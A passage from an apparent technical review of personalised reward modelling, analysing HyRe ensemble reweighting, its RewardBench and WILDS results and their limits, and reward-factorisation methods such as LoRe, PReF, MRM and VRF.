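Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Each weight is a degree of belief that its head is the single best one, so with enough labels the weights concentrate on that head even if a mixture would do better. Suppose three heads always score their preferred response higher by the same margin, and their errors never overlap. One errs on 30% of pairs and the others on 35% each, so exactly one head is wrong on every pair. With equal weights, the two correct heads always outvote the wrong one and accuracy is 100%. After 20 typical labels,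 the heads have made 6, 7 and 7 errors, and the best head holds 58% of the weight. Because this is more than half, that head decides every pair alone, and accuracy falls to 70%. Real heads overlap in their errors, so the effect won't be this neat, but satisfying the axioms doesn't rule it out.

### Error counts against the logistic loss

Lee and colleagues compared error counts with cross-entropy, which for a preference pair is the logistic loss $-\log\sigma(\text{lead})$ used to train reward models. They used three subsets of RewardBench, so each target was a dataset with its own standard rather than a person. DoNotAnswer contains requests that an assistant should refuse, and XSTest (should respond) contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

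| Labelled pairs | DoNotAnswer, error count | DoNotAnswer, cross-entropy | XSTest, error count | XSTest, cross-entropy | Refusals, error count | Refusals, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| 1 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| 5 | 69.1 | 62.6 | 89.3 | 87.4 | 94.0 | 93.2 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 62.3 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 95.2 | 93.2 |

After 10 labels, error counts outperform cross-entropy on all three subsets, by nine points on DoNotAnswer and by two to three on the others. Cross-entropy improves mostly with the first label and barely at all with the next nine. Lee and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy having no upper limit, so one bad pair can decide the outcome.

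Suppose one head gets nine of ten pairs right with a lead of 5 each, and gets the tenth wrong by 12. Its total cross-entropy is 12.06, nearly all of it from the one mistake. A useless head that scores the two answers in every pair almost equally has a total of $10 \times 0.69 = 6.93$, so the update gives it about 170 times the weight of the good head. Under error counting, the good head has one error and the useless one about five, so the good head gets about 55 times the weight. If the user mislabeled the tenth pair by accident, cross-entropy has nearly eliminated the better head, whereas error counting has reduced its weight by a factor of 2.7, which a single later pair can restore.

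The experiment is less clear about whether the size of a lead is useful. Doubling all the scores leaves the error counts unchanged but can nearly double the cross-entropy of a confident mistake. Lee and colleagues set the prior scale to 100 in their preference experiments, which probably makes the heads' leads large, and they didn't shrink the scores to compensate. But cross-entropy did better than error counts on two of the three subsets after one label, when an error count can only sort the heads into two groups. The results do show that plain cross-entropy is a bad default, but a logistic loss with rescaled scores or a cap might combine its advantages with those of error counts.

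The results with error counts also varied more. On DoNotAnswer with 10 labels, the standard deviation was 6.3 points, against 1.7 for cross-entropy.

### Temperature and the number of heads

Lee and colleagues also varied the temperature $\tau$, which divides the error counts before the exponential, so $\tau = 1/\eta$. They averaged accuracy over 10 RewardBench subsets. With equal weights, the 100-head ensemble scored 92.4%. After 20 labels, the results were as follows:

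| Temperature | Implied noise rate | Accuracy after 1 label | Accuracy after 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically 0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| 1 | 27% | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| 2 | 38% | 92.6% | 93.5% |
| 10 | 48% | 92.4% | 92.9% |

At a temperature of 0.01, the heads with the fewest errors get all the weight, and 19 more labels add almost nothing, as one would expect from an update that assumes noiseless labels and so discards a head because of one unlucky pair. At a temperature of 10, the update treats every label as nearly random and barely changes the weights.

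The default scale of 1 did best from five labels onwards, but the error bars are about 0.3 points either way, so the data don't clearly separate it from 0.5 or 2. The theory doesn't fix the scale, so it helps that a developer who is wrong by a factor of two loses very little on these subsets. The same range may not suit people, because most RewardBench pairs have a more or less correct answer and a user's choices may be noisier.

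One experiment varied the number of heads by drawing random subsets from the 100 trained heads and repeating the adaptation without retraining. With 5 heads, accuracy rose from 89.9% with equal weights to 90.9% after 20 labels. With 25 it rose from 92.2% to 93.0%, and with 100 from 92.4% to 93.7%. Most of the improvement from 5 to 100 heads was already present at 25.

Much of that benefit appears before the user has labelled any pairs. Going from 5 heads to 100 adds 2.5 points at that stage, presumably because averaging cancels the random heads' mistakes, while 20 labels add 1.3 points to the full ensemble. More heads also help the adaptation a little, since a larger set is more likely to contain heads that fit the user, and this seems to outweigh the fact that the weights move more slowly.

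### How many heads still count after adaptation

Lee and colleagues summarise the final weights by an effective number of heads,

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k w_k \ln w_k\Big).$$

This equals 100 when 100 heads have equal weight and 1 when a single head has all the weight. It is 2.4 in the four-head example, and still about 93 in the example with one perfect head and 99 heads that made two errors each.

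After 20 labels, the average over 21 RewardBench subsets was 43.1. The lowest value was 21.5, on pairs that people wrote to mislead automatic judges, where the top head held 24% of the weight. The highest was 75.8, on C++ code, where no head held more than 1.5%. The number tends to be lower where heads disagree more, because disagreement produces different error counts. The subsets where the number fell furthest also gained the most accuracy.

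The effective number of 43 mostly reflects how little 20 labels can concentrate the weights at this temperature. If one head matched the target perfectly and the other 99 erred independently on 20% of pairs, the perfect head would typically have 13% of the weight after 20 labels, and the effective number would be about 33. The measured value is compatible with there being a well-matched head among the 100 or none, so it isn't evidence against the idea that adaptation finds the one head that best describes a user. In either case, the user gets a blend of many heads after 20 choices.

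### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A developer may be able to choose which pairs the user labels. Lee and colleagues tried picking them one at a time from an unlabelled pool, recomputing the weights after each answer. One criterion was entropy, which selects the pair for which the weighted ensemble's prediction is most uncertain. Another was BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which subtracts the average entropy of the individual heads from the entropy of their average prediction. If every head gives a pair a 50% chance, the entropy is at its maximum but the BALD score is zero, since either answer would fit all the heads equally well. If half the heads give a 100% chance to one answer and half give it to the other, both scores are at their maximum.

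On RewardBench, equal weights gave an accuracy of 84.4%. Choosing questions at random raised it to 85.3% after one label, 87.0% after five and 88.8% after 40. BALD gave 84.3%, 87.1% and 89.0% at the same points, and entropy gave 84.3%, 86.7% and 89.8%. Both methods were therefore worse than random selection after one label and about as good after five. The clearest advantage was about one point, for entropy after 40 labels, but most users wouldn't have the patience to give that many. The comparison has no error bars, so even that gap may be partly due to chance.

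Part of the reason may be that one noisy answer can't contain much information. At the 27% noise rate the update assumes, a label gives at most 0.16 bits, while identifying one head out of 100 takes 6.6 bits. Identifying it reliably would therefore take at least about 41 labels, even with ideal questions. Chosen pairs are also unrepresentative by design, so a head's error count on them is a poorer guide to its accuracy on ordinary pairs. This is mostly good news for personalisation, because the choices a user already makes in normal use seem nearly as useful as a special questionnaire.

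### What a weighted average cannot express

Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, the difference between the mixture's scores for any two responses lies between the lowest and highest differences among the individual heads, whatever the user has chosen before.

Lee and colleagues describe the limit in terms of the ensemble's span, the set of all functions formed by adding multiples of the heads. If a user's taste lies outside the span, no weighting can reproduce it. HyRe can produce only some of the functions in the span, because it doesn't allow negative multiples. In the length example, where every head prefers short answers, multiplying any head by −1 would give a preference for long ones, which is in the span but which HyRe can't produce.

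The same restriction wastes evidence. A head that gets all of a user's pairs wrong is in one sense as informative as one that gets them all right, since the developer could reverse its predictions, but HyRe gives it the lowest weight in the ensemble. This matters in practice because some of the random heads are wrong far more often than chance, including the one that chose the wrong solution on over 96% of mathematics problems.

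HyRe is even more restricted because the heads' error counts alone determine their weights. Two heads with the same number of errors always get the same weight, even if they failed on different pairs and only one of them complements the rest of the ensemble. After one label, every head that agreed with the user always has 2.7 times the weight of every head that disagreed.

With so few labels, a method this rigid may be justified. Lee and colleagues defend the restriction to positive weights because it trades flexibility for stability. If 100 heads ranked five pairs at random, about three would match all of the user's choices and about three would match none. A method that also allowed negative weights could reverse the second group, so it would find about six heads that seem to fit the user perfectly, though none would predict the next choice better than chance. Negative weights make more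 sense when there are only a few scoring functions and a developer has learned them from the choices of known users.

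## What tests of head reweighting show

Lee and colleagues tested HyRe on 32 preference datasets from four collections (28 datasets in the 2024 version of the paper). They fitted separate weights to each dataset, so each "user" in these experiments is a dataset, not an identified person.

PERSONA comes closest. It has 1,000 synthetic personas with 200 preference pairs each, and Lee and colleagues sampled ten. Each persona is a list of attributes such as age, job, religion, personality scores and a "defining quirk". One is a retired paediatrician who cooks traditional Scottish meals. Another is a one-year-old boy who plays with his food. A child that age can't judge chatbot answers, so a person or a model must have made up his opinions about them.

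The five users in Elix are reading levels, from elementary school to expert. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the preferred answer in each pair is the one that scores better for comprehension at that level. Anthropic HH contains real people's choices, but one "user" is everyone who judged helpfulness and the other is everyone who judged harmlessness. HyRe improved accuracy on both objectives, but less than fine-tuning on the full training sets did.

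In tests on Ai2's *RewardBench*, each "user" is a type of task, such as coding problems in Rust. The tasks fall into four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. According to the *RewardBench* paper, many of the answer pairs have a checkable reason why one answer is better, such as a bug or a factual error in the other. Few people would prefer code with a bug, so *RewardBench* mostly tests adaptation to a type of task rather than to personal taste.

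### The 20% gain

Averaged over 18 datasets from three of the collections, HyRe outperformed the original 2-billion-parameter reward model after one to five labels per dataset. Lee and colleagues published the separate Elix and PERSONA results as curves, without exact figures, but in the introduction to the 2024 version they claim an average accuracy gain of 20% on "5 distinct evaluation personas". Elix has five reading levels and the PERSONA sample has ten personas, so the figure presumably comes from Elix. They don't specify whether 20% means percentage points, which would raise a starting accuracy of 60%, for example, to 80%, or a relative increase, which would raise it to 72%.

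The baseline for this gain is the previous best reward model of the same size, a static model that ranks the answers the same way for every reader. On Elix it must be wrong for some readers whenever readers at different levels prefer different answers, as in the population split between people who always want short answers and people who always want long ones.

Any method that can find out the reader's level should gain a lot on Elix. A developer could also ask for the level and add it to the prompt, and a reward model given that information would be a harder baseline to beat. Elix is also an easy case for random heads, because reading level is close to a single dimension. The 20% figure is good evidence that HyRe can pick up one strong, shared feature from a few labels. It doesn't show how HyRe compares with other uses of the same labels, such as putting them in GPT-4o-mini's prompt, which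 Lee and colleagues tested separately.

### RewardBench, row by row

The table gives pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, for two backbones, GRM-Gemma2-2B and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. "Overall" is the figure Lee and colleagues report, and the last column is the plain average of the four categories.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
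| 2B, original | 88.4 | 93.0 | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 88.4 |
| 2B, equal weights | 87.1 | 96.4 | 73.1 | 87.4 | 89.8 | 86.7 |
| 2B, 1 label per subset | 86.5 | 92.4 | 71.5 | 85.1 | 92.5 | 85.4 |
| 2B, 5 labels | 88.5 | 95.0 | 72.5 | 90.3 | 93.1 | 87.7 |
| 2B, 10 labels | 89.7 | 96.4 | 74.7 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 89.3 |
| 2B, best possible weights | 93.1 | 98.3 | 83.4 | 96.7 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| 8B, original | 94.0 | 94.7 | 88.6 | 92.7 | 96.7 | 93.2 |
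| 8B, equal weights | 94.0 | 95.0 | 87.2 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 |
| 8B, 1 label per subset | 94.3 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 93.4 |
| 8B, 5 labels | 94.7 | 95.5 | 88.6 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 93.8 |
| 8B, 10 labels | 95.0 | 95.9 | 89.3 | 93.5 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| 8B, best possible weights | 97.2 | 99.2 | 93.0 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 96.9 |

In a 2025 workshop abstract, Lee and colleagues claimed that as few as five pairs per target let HyRe surpass the best reward models on RewardBench at both sizes. At 2B, the claim rests on HyRe's 88.5 against the original model's 88.4, but only the original model's score is a plain average of the four categories. HyRe's plain average is 87.7, which is 0.7 points behind, and its 88.5 may weight the subsets differently. With ten labels, HyRe leads by 1.3 or 0.9 points, depending on the measure.

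The 8B claim also holds when overall scores are computed as plain averages. The original model's reported 94.0 is higher than its plain average of 93.2, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists a Skywork 8B model with almost identical category scores at 93.1. But the reported HyRe scores are higher than their plain averages by a similar amount, so the gain from ten labels is about one point on either measure.

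Replacing the original head with 100 partly random ones lowers the 2B model's overall score by 1.3 points before the user has labelled anything, and Safety falls from 92.2 to 87.4. One label per subset makes the overall score slightly worse. Ten labels add 2.6 points to the equal-weights score, but half of that gain only restores the original model's accuracy. Chat Hard is still 2.5 points below the original model after ten labels. Keeping the original head in the ensemble with a large starting weight might avoid this loss, and the Bayesian derivation allows unequal starting weights.

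The row for the best possible weights uses the test labels to choose the weights, so no real method could be expected to match it. HyRe gains 2.6 of the 6.0 points between equal weights and this ceiling at 2B, and 1.0 of 3.2 at 8B. The ceiling is probably too high, because it includes luck. Lee and colleagues also report 91.8 at 2B for picking the single best head on each subset, again with the test labels. If all 100 heads were equally good, each right on 87% of pairs with independent errors, the luckiest head would still score about 94% on a subset of 110 pairs, which is about the average size here. Real heads share many of their errors, so luck would raise the top score less, but a best head at 91.8 doesn't prove that the ensemble contains specialists.

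### What the labels give away

Each subset supplies its own labels, and the static models use none of them. Lee and colleagues count 27 subsets in RewardBench, so ten labels per subset make 270 labels and 27 sets of weights. This compares one general reward model with 27 specialised ones, each given examples from the dataset it is tested on. That's a reasonable picture of personalisation, where a user does supply labels. It's less fair as a leaderboard comparison, because the competitors could have used those labels too.

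In the Safety category, a few labels can reveal whether refusing or answering is right for a whole subset. XSTest has one subset of dangerous requests, which should be refused, and another of harmless requests that only sound dangerous, which should be answered. A static model has to distinguish the two kinds of request to do well on both subsets, since always preferring refusals would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. HyRe fits separate weights to each subset, so it could do well on both without making that distinction, by favouring refusals in one and answers in the other.

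Some heads in the ensemble do seem suited to this shortcut. On a subset of offensive requests, one head was right on every pair and another was wrong on every pair, as one would expect if some heads lean for or against refusals. With ten labels, reweighting at 2B raises Safety by 5.0 points over equal weights, more than any other category, and this accounts for about half of the improvement in the plain average. At 8B the shortcut matters less, as Safety rises by only 0.5 points while Chat Hard rises by 2.1. A similar shortcut could work in mathematics if correct solutions tend to look different from wrong ones.

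If a user always or never wants refusals, personalisation should learn that preference. But a real user wants one assistant that handles both requests it should refuse and requests it should answer, and nobody will sort that user's future prompts into subsets beforehand.

### "State of the art" in 2024 and in 2026

Lee and colleagues compared HyRe with its own 2-billion-parameter backbone, which had the best RewardBench score at that size when they began. They also point out that HyRe beats many much larger models. For the 2B model in the table, most of this advantage comes from the backbone, which scored 88.4 before adaptation, already above the 86.7 that GPT-4o scored as a judge in August 2024. An older backbone, GRM-Gemma-2B, supports the claim better because it started below GPT-4o, at 84.5, and reached 87.2 with ten labels per subset. Across the three backbones, ten labels removed between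 11% and 17% of the original model's errors, so a stronger backbone doesn't seem to make adaptation useless.

Newer models have since overtaken both backbones in the table. The Skywork model ranked first on RewardBench at release, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists it as 11th and GRM-Gemma2-2B as 40th on the leaderboard by September 2025. The static models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, brought much larger gains than ten labels did. The 1.7-billion-parameter version beats the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average over seven benchmarks, and the 8-billion version ranked first among open reward models on all seven.

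Scores on RewardBench were also nearing the maximum. The 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM scores 95.1 on it without adaptation, about the same as HyRe's 95.0 at 8B. RewardBench's successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), is harder. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it as 1,865 cases in six subsets, most of them with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on those. In *Skill-RM* (2026), INF-ORM scores 76.5 on the new benchmark, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 84.1. HyRe's published results cover only the first RewardBench, so its lead at 2B and 8B is over the static models of 2024. Nobody has shown what ten labels would add to a 2025 backbone.

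A one-point difference on the original RewardBench also may not mean much, because *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on it went with worse results after RLHF. Scores on *RewardBench 2* track more closely how useful a reward model is for picking the best of several sampled answers, though the paper still describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

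### Other ways of combining the heads

HyRe might owe its results to the ensemble and not to the exponential weights, so Lee and colleagues compared several ways of combining heads on the RewardBench datasets:

| Method | Labels per dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0 | 59.0% |
| Weighting by confidence | 0 | 68.3% |
| Weighting by entropy | 0 | 68.4% |
| Average of the scores | 0 | 83.4% |
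| Average of the probabilities | 0 | 83.7% |
| Majority vote | 0 | 83.7% |
| Convex optimisation | 40 | 84.5% |
| HyRe | 1 | 83.9% |
| HyRe | 5 | 85.7% |
| HyRe | 10 | 86.3% |
| HyRe | 40 | 87.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from plain averaging, which needs no labels. Comparing against the single model's 59.0% probably overstates this gain. The average head disagreed with the full ensemble on only 19% of pairs, so its accuracy must be at least about 64%, which is 19 points below the ensemble's. The single model is either worse than most heads or comes from a different ensemble.

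Confidence and entropy weighting give more weight to the heads that are most certain about a particular pair, and they do 15 points worse than weighting all heads equally. This makes sense for an ensemble with large random priors, where a head is often certain because its frozen random part shifts its prediction strongly in one direction, whether or not that direction is correct.

Convex optimisation, the only competing method that uses labels, does worse with 40 labels than HyRe does with five. Shahhosseini and colleagues proposed it in 2022 to choose the weights that minimise the combined ensemble's error on labelled examples. It has up to 99 free weights to fit to those 40 labels, so it can match them very closely in ways that don't carry over to new pairs. This result supports the argument for HyRe's rigid update when adaptation sets are small, at least against the one more flexible method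 in the comparison.

### Adaptation sets with more than one purpose

A user's history of choices may cover different tasks, such as coding and medical advice. Lee and colleagues tested HyRe on this kind of history by mixing labels from different subsets in one adaptation set. They report that HyRe kept 97% of its gain, but that figure applies only to the mathematics problems, and on XSTest it kept about 40%.

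The loss can vary so much because the update weights heads by how many errors they make. If the extra labels add the same number of errors to every head, they cancel out and do no harm. But suppose one head always prefers refusals and another always prefers answers, and the set has five pairs in which refusing is right and five in which answering is right. Each head makes five errors, so they get equal weights, even though each is always right on half of the user's requests.

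A developer could keep separate error counts for different kinds of prompt, but each count would then be based on fewer labels, and the system would need a way to classify each new prompt. For personalisation, the mixed test is more informative than the main RewardBench table, and the 40% figure suggests that gains measured one subset at a time are optimistic.

### Shifts that reweighting doesn't fix

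HyRe can use any labelled data, not just preferences, because a head can be right or wrong about any labelled example. Lee and colleagues also tested it on WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. In Camelyon17, a classifier looks for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that contributed no training images. The other datasets here involve detecting toxic comments (CivilComments), predicting the star ratings of product reviews (Amazon), classifying satellite photographs (FMoW) and identifying animals photographed by automatic cameras (iWildCam). The scores below are accuracies in percent, except for iWildCam's, which combines missed animals and false alarms and is averaged over species. The brackets give the standard deviation between training runs.

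| Dataset | Ordinary training | Ensemble, equal weights | Ensemble with HyRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 (6.4) | 71.5 (3.4) | 75.2 (5.3) |
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0 (3.6) | 58.1 (2.2) | 58.1 (0.2) |
| Amazon, 10th percentile | 53.8 (0.8) | 54.2 (0.6) | 54.2 (0.6) |
| FMoW, worst region | 31.3 (0.2) | 32.8 (0.4) | 32.8 (0.4) |
| iWildCam | 30.8 (1.3) | 30.9 (0.8) | 31.0 (0.8) |

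On four of the five datasets, the ensemble helps a little and reweighting adds practically nothing. On the fifth, Camelyon17, reweighting adds 3.7 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs. HyRe scores 75.2% there, close to the 77.1% of LISA, which also uses labels showing which hospital each training image came from.

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to changes in the structure of the data. They say reweighting helps when the new data reflect a disagreement about what is preferable. This fits the contrast between Elix and most of WILDS, but Camelyon17 is harder to explain this way, because a new hospital with different staining and scanners is a structural change, and nobody disagrees about what counts as a tumour.

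The 2024 version attributes the failures to shifts that leave the task no more underspecified than it was on the training data, an explanation that may cover more of the cases. If the training data already determine how a model should treat the new inputs, the heads will mostly agree on them, and reweighting can't change much. The spread between ordinary training runs is a rough measure of underspecification, since runs that differ only by chance will diverge where the training data leave the answer open. The spread is 6.4 points on Camelyon17, the only dataset with a clear gain, and 1.3 or less on Amazon, FMoW and iWildCam. CivilComments fits less well, with a spread of 3.6 and no gain. A developer could make a similar check before collecting any labels by measuring how often the heads disagree on a user's prompts, though disagreement wouldn't guarantee a gain.

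The Amazon dataset could have been a better test of personalisation than any of the preference datasets. Its test reviews come from real people who wrote none of the training reviews, and its score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which measures how well a model works for people it fits badly. Some reviewers give a product four stars when others would describe it in the same words and give it five. Lee and colleagues appear to have fitted one set of weights to all the test reviewers as a group, which can't capture such differences. Fitting the weights to each reviewer's earlier ratings would have tested HyRe on real individuals.

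## Weighting reward functions learned from known users

HyRe's heads differ mostly because of random numbers, since its training labels are anonymous. If the data record who made each choice, a developer can instead learn the scoring functions from the ways people disagree. User $u$'s reward is then

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,\phi_k(x,y),$$

where all users share the base reward functions $\phi_k$, and the user weights $w_{uk}$ belong to one person. This approach is known as reward factorisation. During training, the developer adjusts the base functions and the weights of all the known users together, to minimise the logistic loss on each person's own choices. For a new user, the developer keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the $K$ weights.

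In the length example, a single base function that measures shortness is enough for the split population, because training gives positive weights to people who want short answers and negative weights to people who want long ones. In the wavering population, the same training would give everyone roughly the same small positive weight.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) explain in *LoRe* that the idea comes from recommender systems. These systems work with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each item, and very few cells filled in. If every row is a mixture of the same few patterns, the filled cells can be enough to estimate the rest. An AI system has far too many possible answers to give each a column, so a network computes the patterns from the text. In the simplest version of LoRe, this network is a single matrix that turns a frozen backbone's vector into $K$ scores.

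Two other groups proposed nearly the same model. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) call the base functions "reward features". In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call their version PReF. Barreto and colleagues describe the three architectures as the same, but LoRe allows only some of the weights that the other two allow.

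### How many people, and how many choices from each

Base functions learned from known users have to work for strangers too. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population. With $m$ raters who each label $n$ pairs, the gap for any one fixed model is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

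$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from pair to pair for one person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. More labels per rater shrink only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term. If both variances and $\delta$ are 0.05, 100 raters with 100 labels each give a bound of 0.075, and unlimited labels from the same 100 people would only lower it to 0.074. One label each from 10,000 raters gives 0.009.

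For a fixed budget of labels, the bound is smallest when every label comes from a different rater, and Barreto and colleagues suggest collecting data that way where possible. But one label per rater isn't enough to distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who are each inconsistent, so a model can't learn from the data how tastes vary. The bound doesn't account for this because it applies to a model chosen in advance. When Barreto and colleagues extend it to choosing the best model from a set, the extra term for the size of the set can grow with the number of possible users. In practice, it is better to recruit many people and collect at least several choices from each.

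PReF also needs different people to judge the same pairs. Its training starts from a table of users against answer pairs, where each cell is 1 or 0 depending on which answer the user chose. A singular value decomposition (SVD) extracts the few patterns that explain most of the table, and these become the starting values for the base functions and the weights. Ordinary training then refines both. The starting values matter because the loss depends on the product of two unknowns, which gives it many local minima. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values, results varied much more from run to run.

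Few datasets have the required overlap, with different people judging the same pair. PRISM's designers avoided it, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models imitate the participants and produce 50 judgements per prompt. Their other training set, Attributes, is also synthetic. It has seven attributes, such as length, each with two opposite traits, and 84 simulated users, one for each pair of traits from different attributes. LoRe doesn't need the overlap because its loss uses each person's pairs separately.

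The developer must also choose $K$, the number of base functions. With 40 answers per new user on the augmented PRISM data, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six. Barreto and colleagues used up to 128, but warn that too many can turn the model into a separate reward model for each rater, with nothing shared that applies to new users.

### Signed and non-negative weights

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, while PReF and the reward-feature model allow any real numbers. The difference is easiest to see with a single base function, $s$, that scores shortness:

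| User | $s$ alone, weight at least 0 | $s$ alone, any weight | $s$ and $-s$, non-negative weights that sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes short answers | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Likes long answers | impossible | −1 | 0 and 1 |

With one reward function $s$ and non-negative weights, nobody can dislike what another person likes. The weight can change the predicted strength of someone's preference for short answers, but not the order of the answers. If the weights must also add up to 1, every user's weight is 1 and there is no personalisation. A signed weight on $s$ can replace two opposed functions, since weights of $w$ and $1-w$ on $s$ and $-s$ give a reward of $(2w-1)s$.

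With non-negative weights, though, $K+1$ suitable functions can replace $K$ functions with signed weights, so not every function needs an opposite. For example, signed weights on a function that rewards shortness and one that rewards formality can represent any combination of the two tastes. Non-negative weights can do the same if a third function penalises both equally. Someone who dislikes short answers and is neutral about formality gets equal weights on the formality function and the third function, whose formality terms cancel. The constraint is therefore a small limitation if training finds suitable functions, but a LoRe model and a PReF model with the same $K$ are not equally flexible.

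The constraint also preserves preferences that all the base functions share. Suppose two base functions both score working code 2 points above broken code but score length differently. LoRe will then score working code 2 points above broken code for every user. With signed weights, a user who picks the broken program by mistake in their first comparison gets negative weights on both functions, and the model predicts that they prefer broken code. More choices would correct this, but an assistant might have to act on the first few.

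Weights that add up to 1 can't represent a preference stronger than the base functions allow. If $s$ and $-s$ each separate two answers by 1 point, the model can never give a choice more than 73% probability, even for someone who has picked the short answer 50 times in a row. The base functions therefore have to represent preferences at least as strong as those of the most decisive user. This limit affects the predicted probabilities but not which answer the model ranks first.

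Signed weights also make the base functions harder to interpret. Multiplying a function and every user's weight on it by −1 leaves all rewards unchanged, as does replacing the functions with suitable mixtures of one another. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore showed GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring answers along each main direction and asked it to name the direction. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to the attributes used to build the data. Each label describes two opposite ends, as expected when some users weight a function positively and others negatively.

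### Fitting a new user and choosing the questions

Let $\Delta_i$ be the list of differences in base scores between the answer the user chose in pair $i$ and the one they rejected. PReF picks the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(w^\top\Delta_i\big) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

This is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It has a single minimum, so adapting the model to a new person avoids the difficulties of training. The penalty is necessary because, if some weights reproduce all the user's choices, doubling them always lowers the first term, so without a penalty the weights would grow without limit. With 32 base functions and ten choices, such weights nearly always exist, even if the choices are random.

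To save the user effort, PReF picks questions about the directions in which the weights are most uncertain. It measures what the answers have already revealed with the matrix

$$H = \beta I + \sum_i \sigma'\big(w^\top\Delta_i\big)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top,$$

and looks for a pair with the largest $\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta$. Take one base function for length and one for formality, with $\beta = 0.1$. Before the first question, this uncertainty is 10 for both. If the user picks between two answers that differ by 1 on length alone, the fitted weight on length is about 1.6 in size and its uncertainty falls to 4.2, while formality is still at 10. The next question should therefore be about formality. PReF doesn't have to find such a pair in a fixed pool, because it can steer a language model to write two answers that differ in the direction it needs.

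In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones, a much bigger reduction than HyRe got from choosing its questions. One likely reason is that PReF learns only about six numbers and can isolate them one at a time, while HyRe must distinguish 100 heads using existing pairs that differ in many ways at once. Simulated users may also answer such contrived questions more consistently than people would. The number of answers needed is ten in the paper's abstract and 10 to 20 in its introduction, and the study with human volunteers used 15.

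### Starting from what other users are like

PReF's penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and zero weights give every answer the same score. A user who hasn't answered anything is therefore treated as indifferent to everything, although the developer already knows what most people like. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, make the starting point part of what the model learns. In their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), every user starts from shared weights $w_0$ and takes one gradient step on their own choices:

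$$w_u = w_0 + \alpha\sum_i \Big(1-\sigma\big(w_0^\top\Delta_i\big)\Big)\,\Delta_i.$$

The step is largest for choices that the starting weights $w_0$ predicted badly. During training, MRM takes this step on 10% of a known user's pairs, then measures the loss on the other 90%. It changes $w_0$ and the base functions to reduce that loss. This favors starting weights that adapt well, which may differ from the weights that suit the average person best. The formula allows negative weights.

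MRM also emphasises users it still predicts badly after the step. It multiplies a user's loss $L$ by $\sigma((L-\tau)/\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is a threshold set from the losses in the current batch. With the default settings, a batch has two users, $\tau$ is the median of their losses and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the losses are 0.9 and 0.5, the multipliers are about 0.6 and 0.4, so the emphasis is mild. It could also backfire, since a high loss may mean that a user has an unusual taste or that they choose inconsistently, which no base function can fix. Removing the emphasis changed average accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the learned starting point reduced accuracy the most.

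It is less certain how personal the resulting weights are. Cai and colleagues used two base functions and took the step with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient. If Adam starts afresh for each user, its first step moves every weight by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. On PRISM that rate was 0.001, so each weight would go up or down by about 0.001, and users could get only four different pairs of weights. The base functions may have learned to produce scores large enough for such small changes to matter. But none of the three ablations removes the step, so they don't separate the effect of better personalisation from that of a better shared model.

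Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, avoid fitting the new user's weights altogether. Their method, VRF, trains a small network to turn each of the user's choices into a Gaussian distribution over positions in a shared "preference space". Multiplying these distributions gives one distribution for the user, with a mean and a spread. Each base function also has its own distribution in that space, and it gets more weight the closer it is to the user's. So VRF has a distribution over where the user is, but it turns this into a single set of weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. (The paper describes PReF's weights as constrained in the same way, but PReF's own formulas leave them free.)

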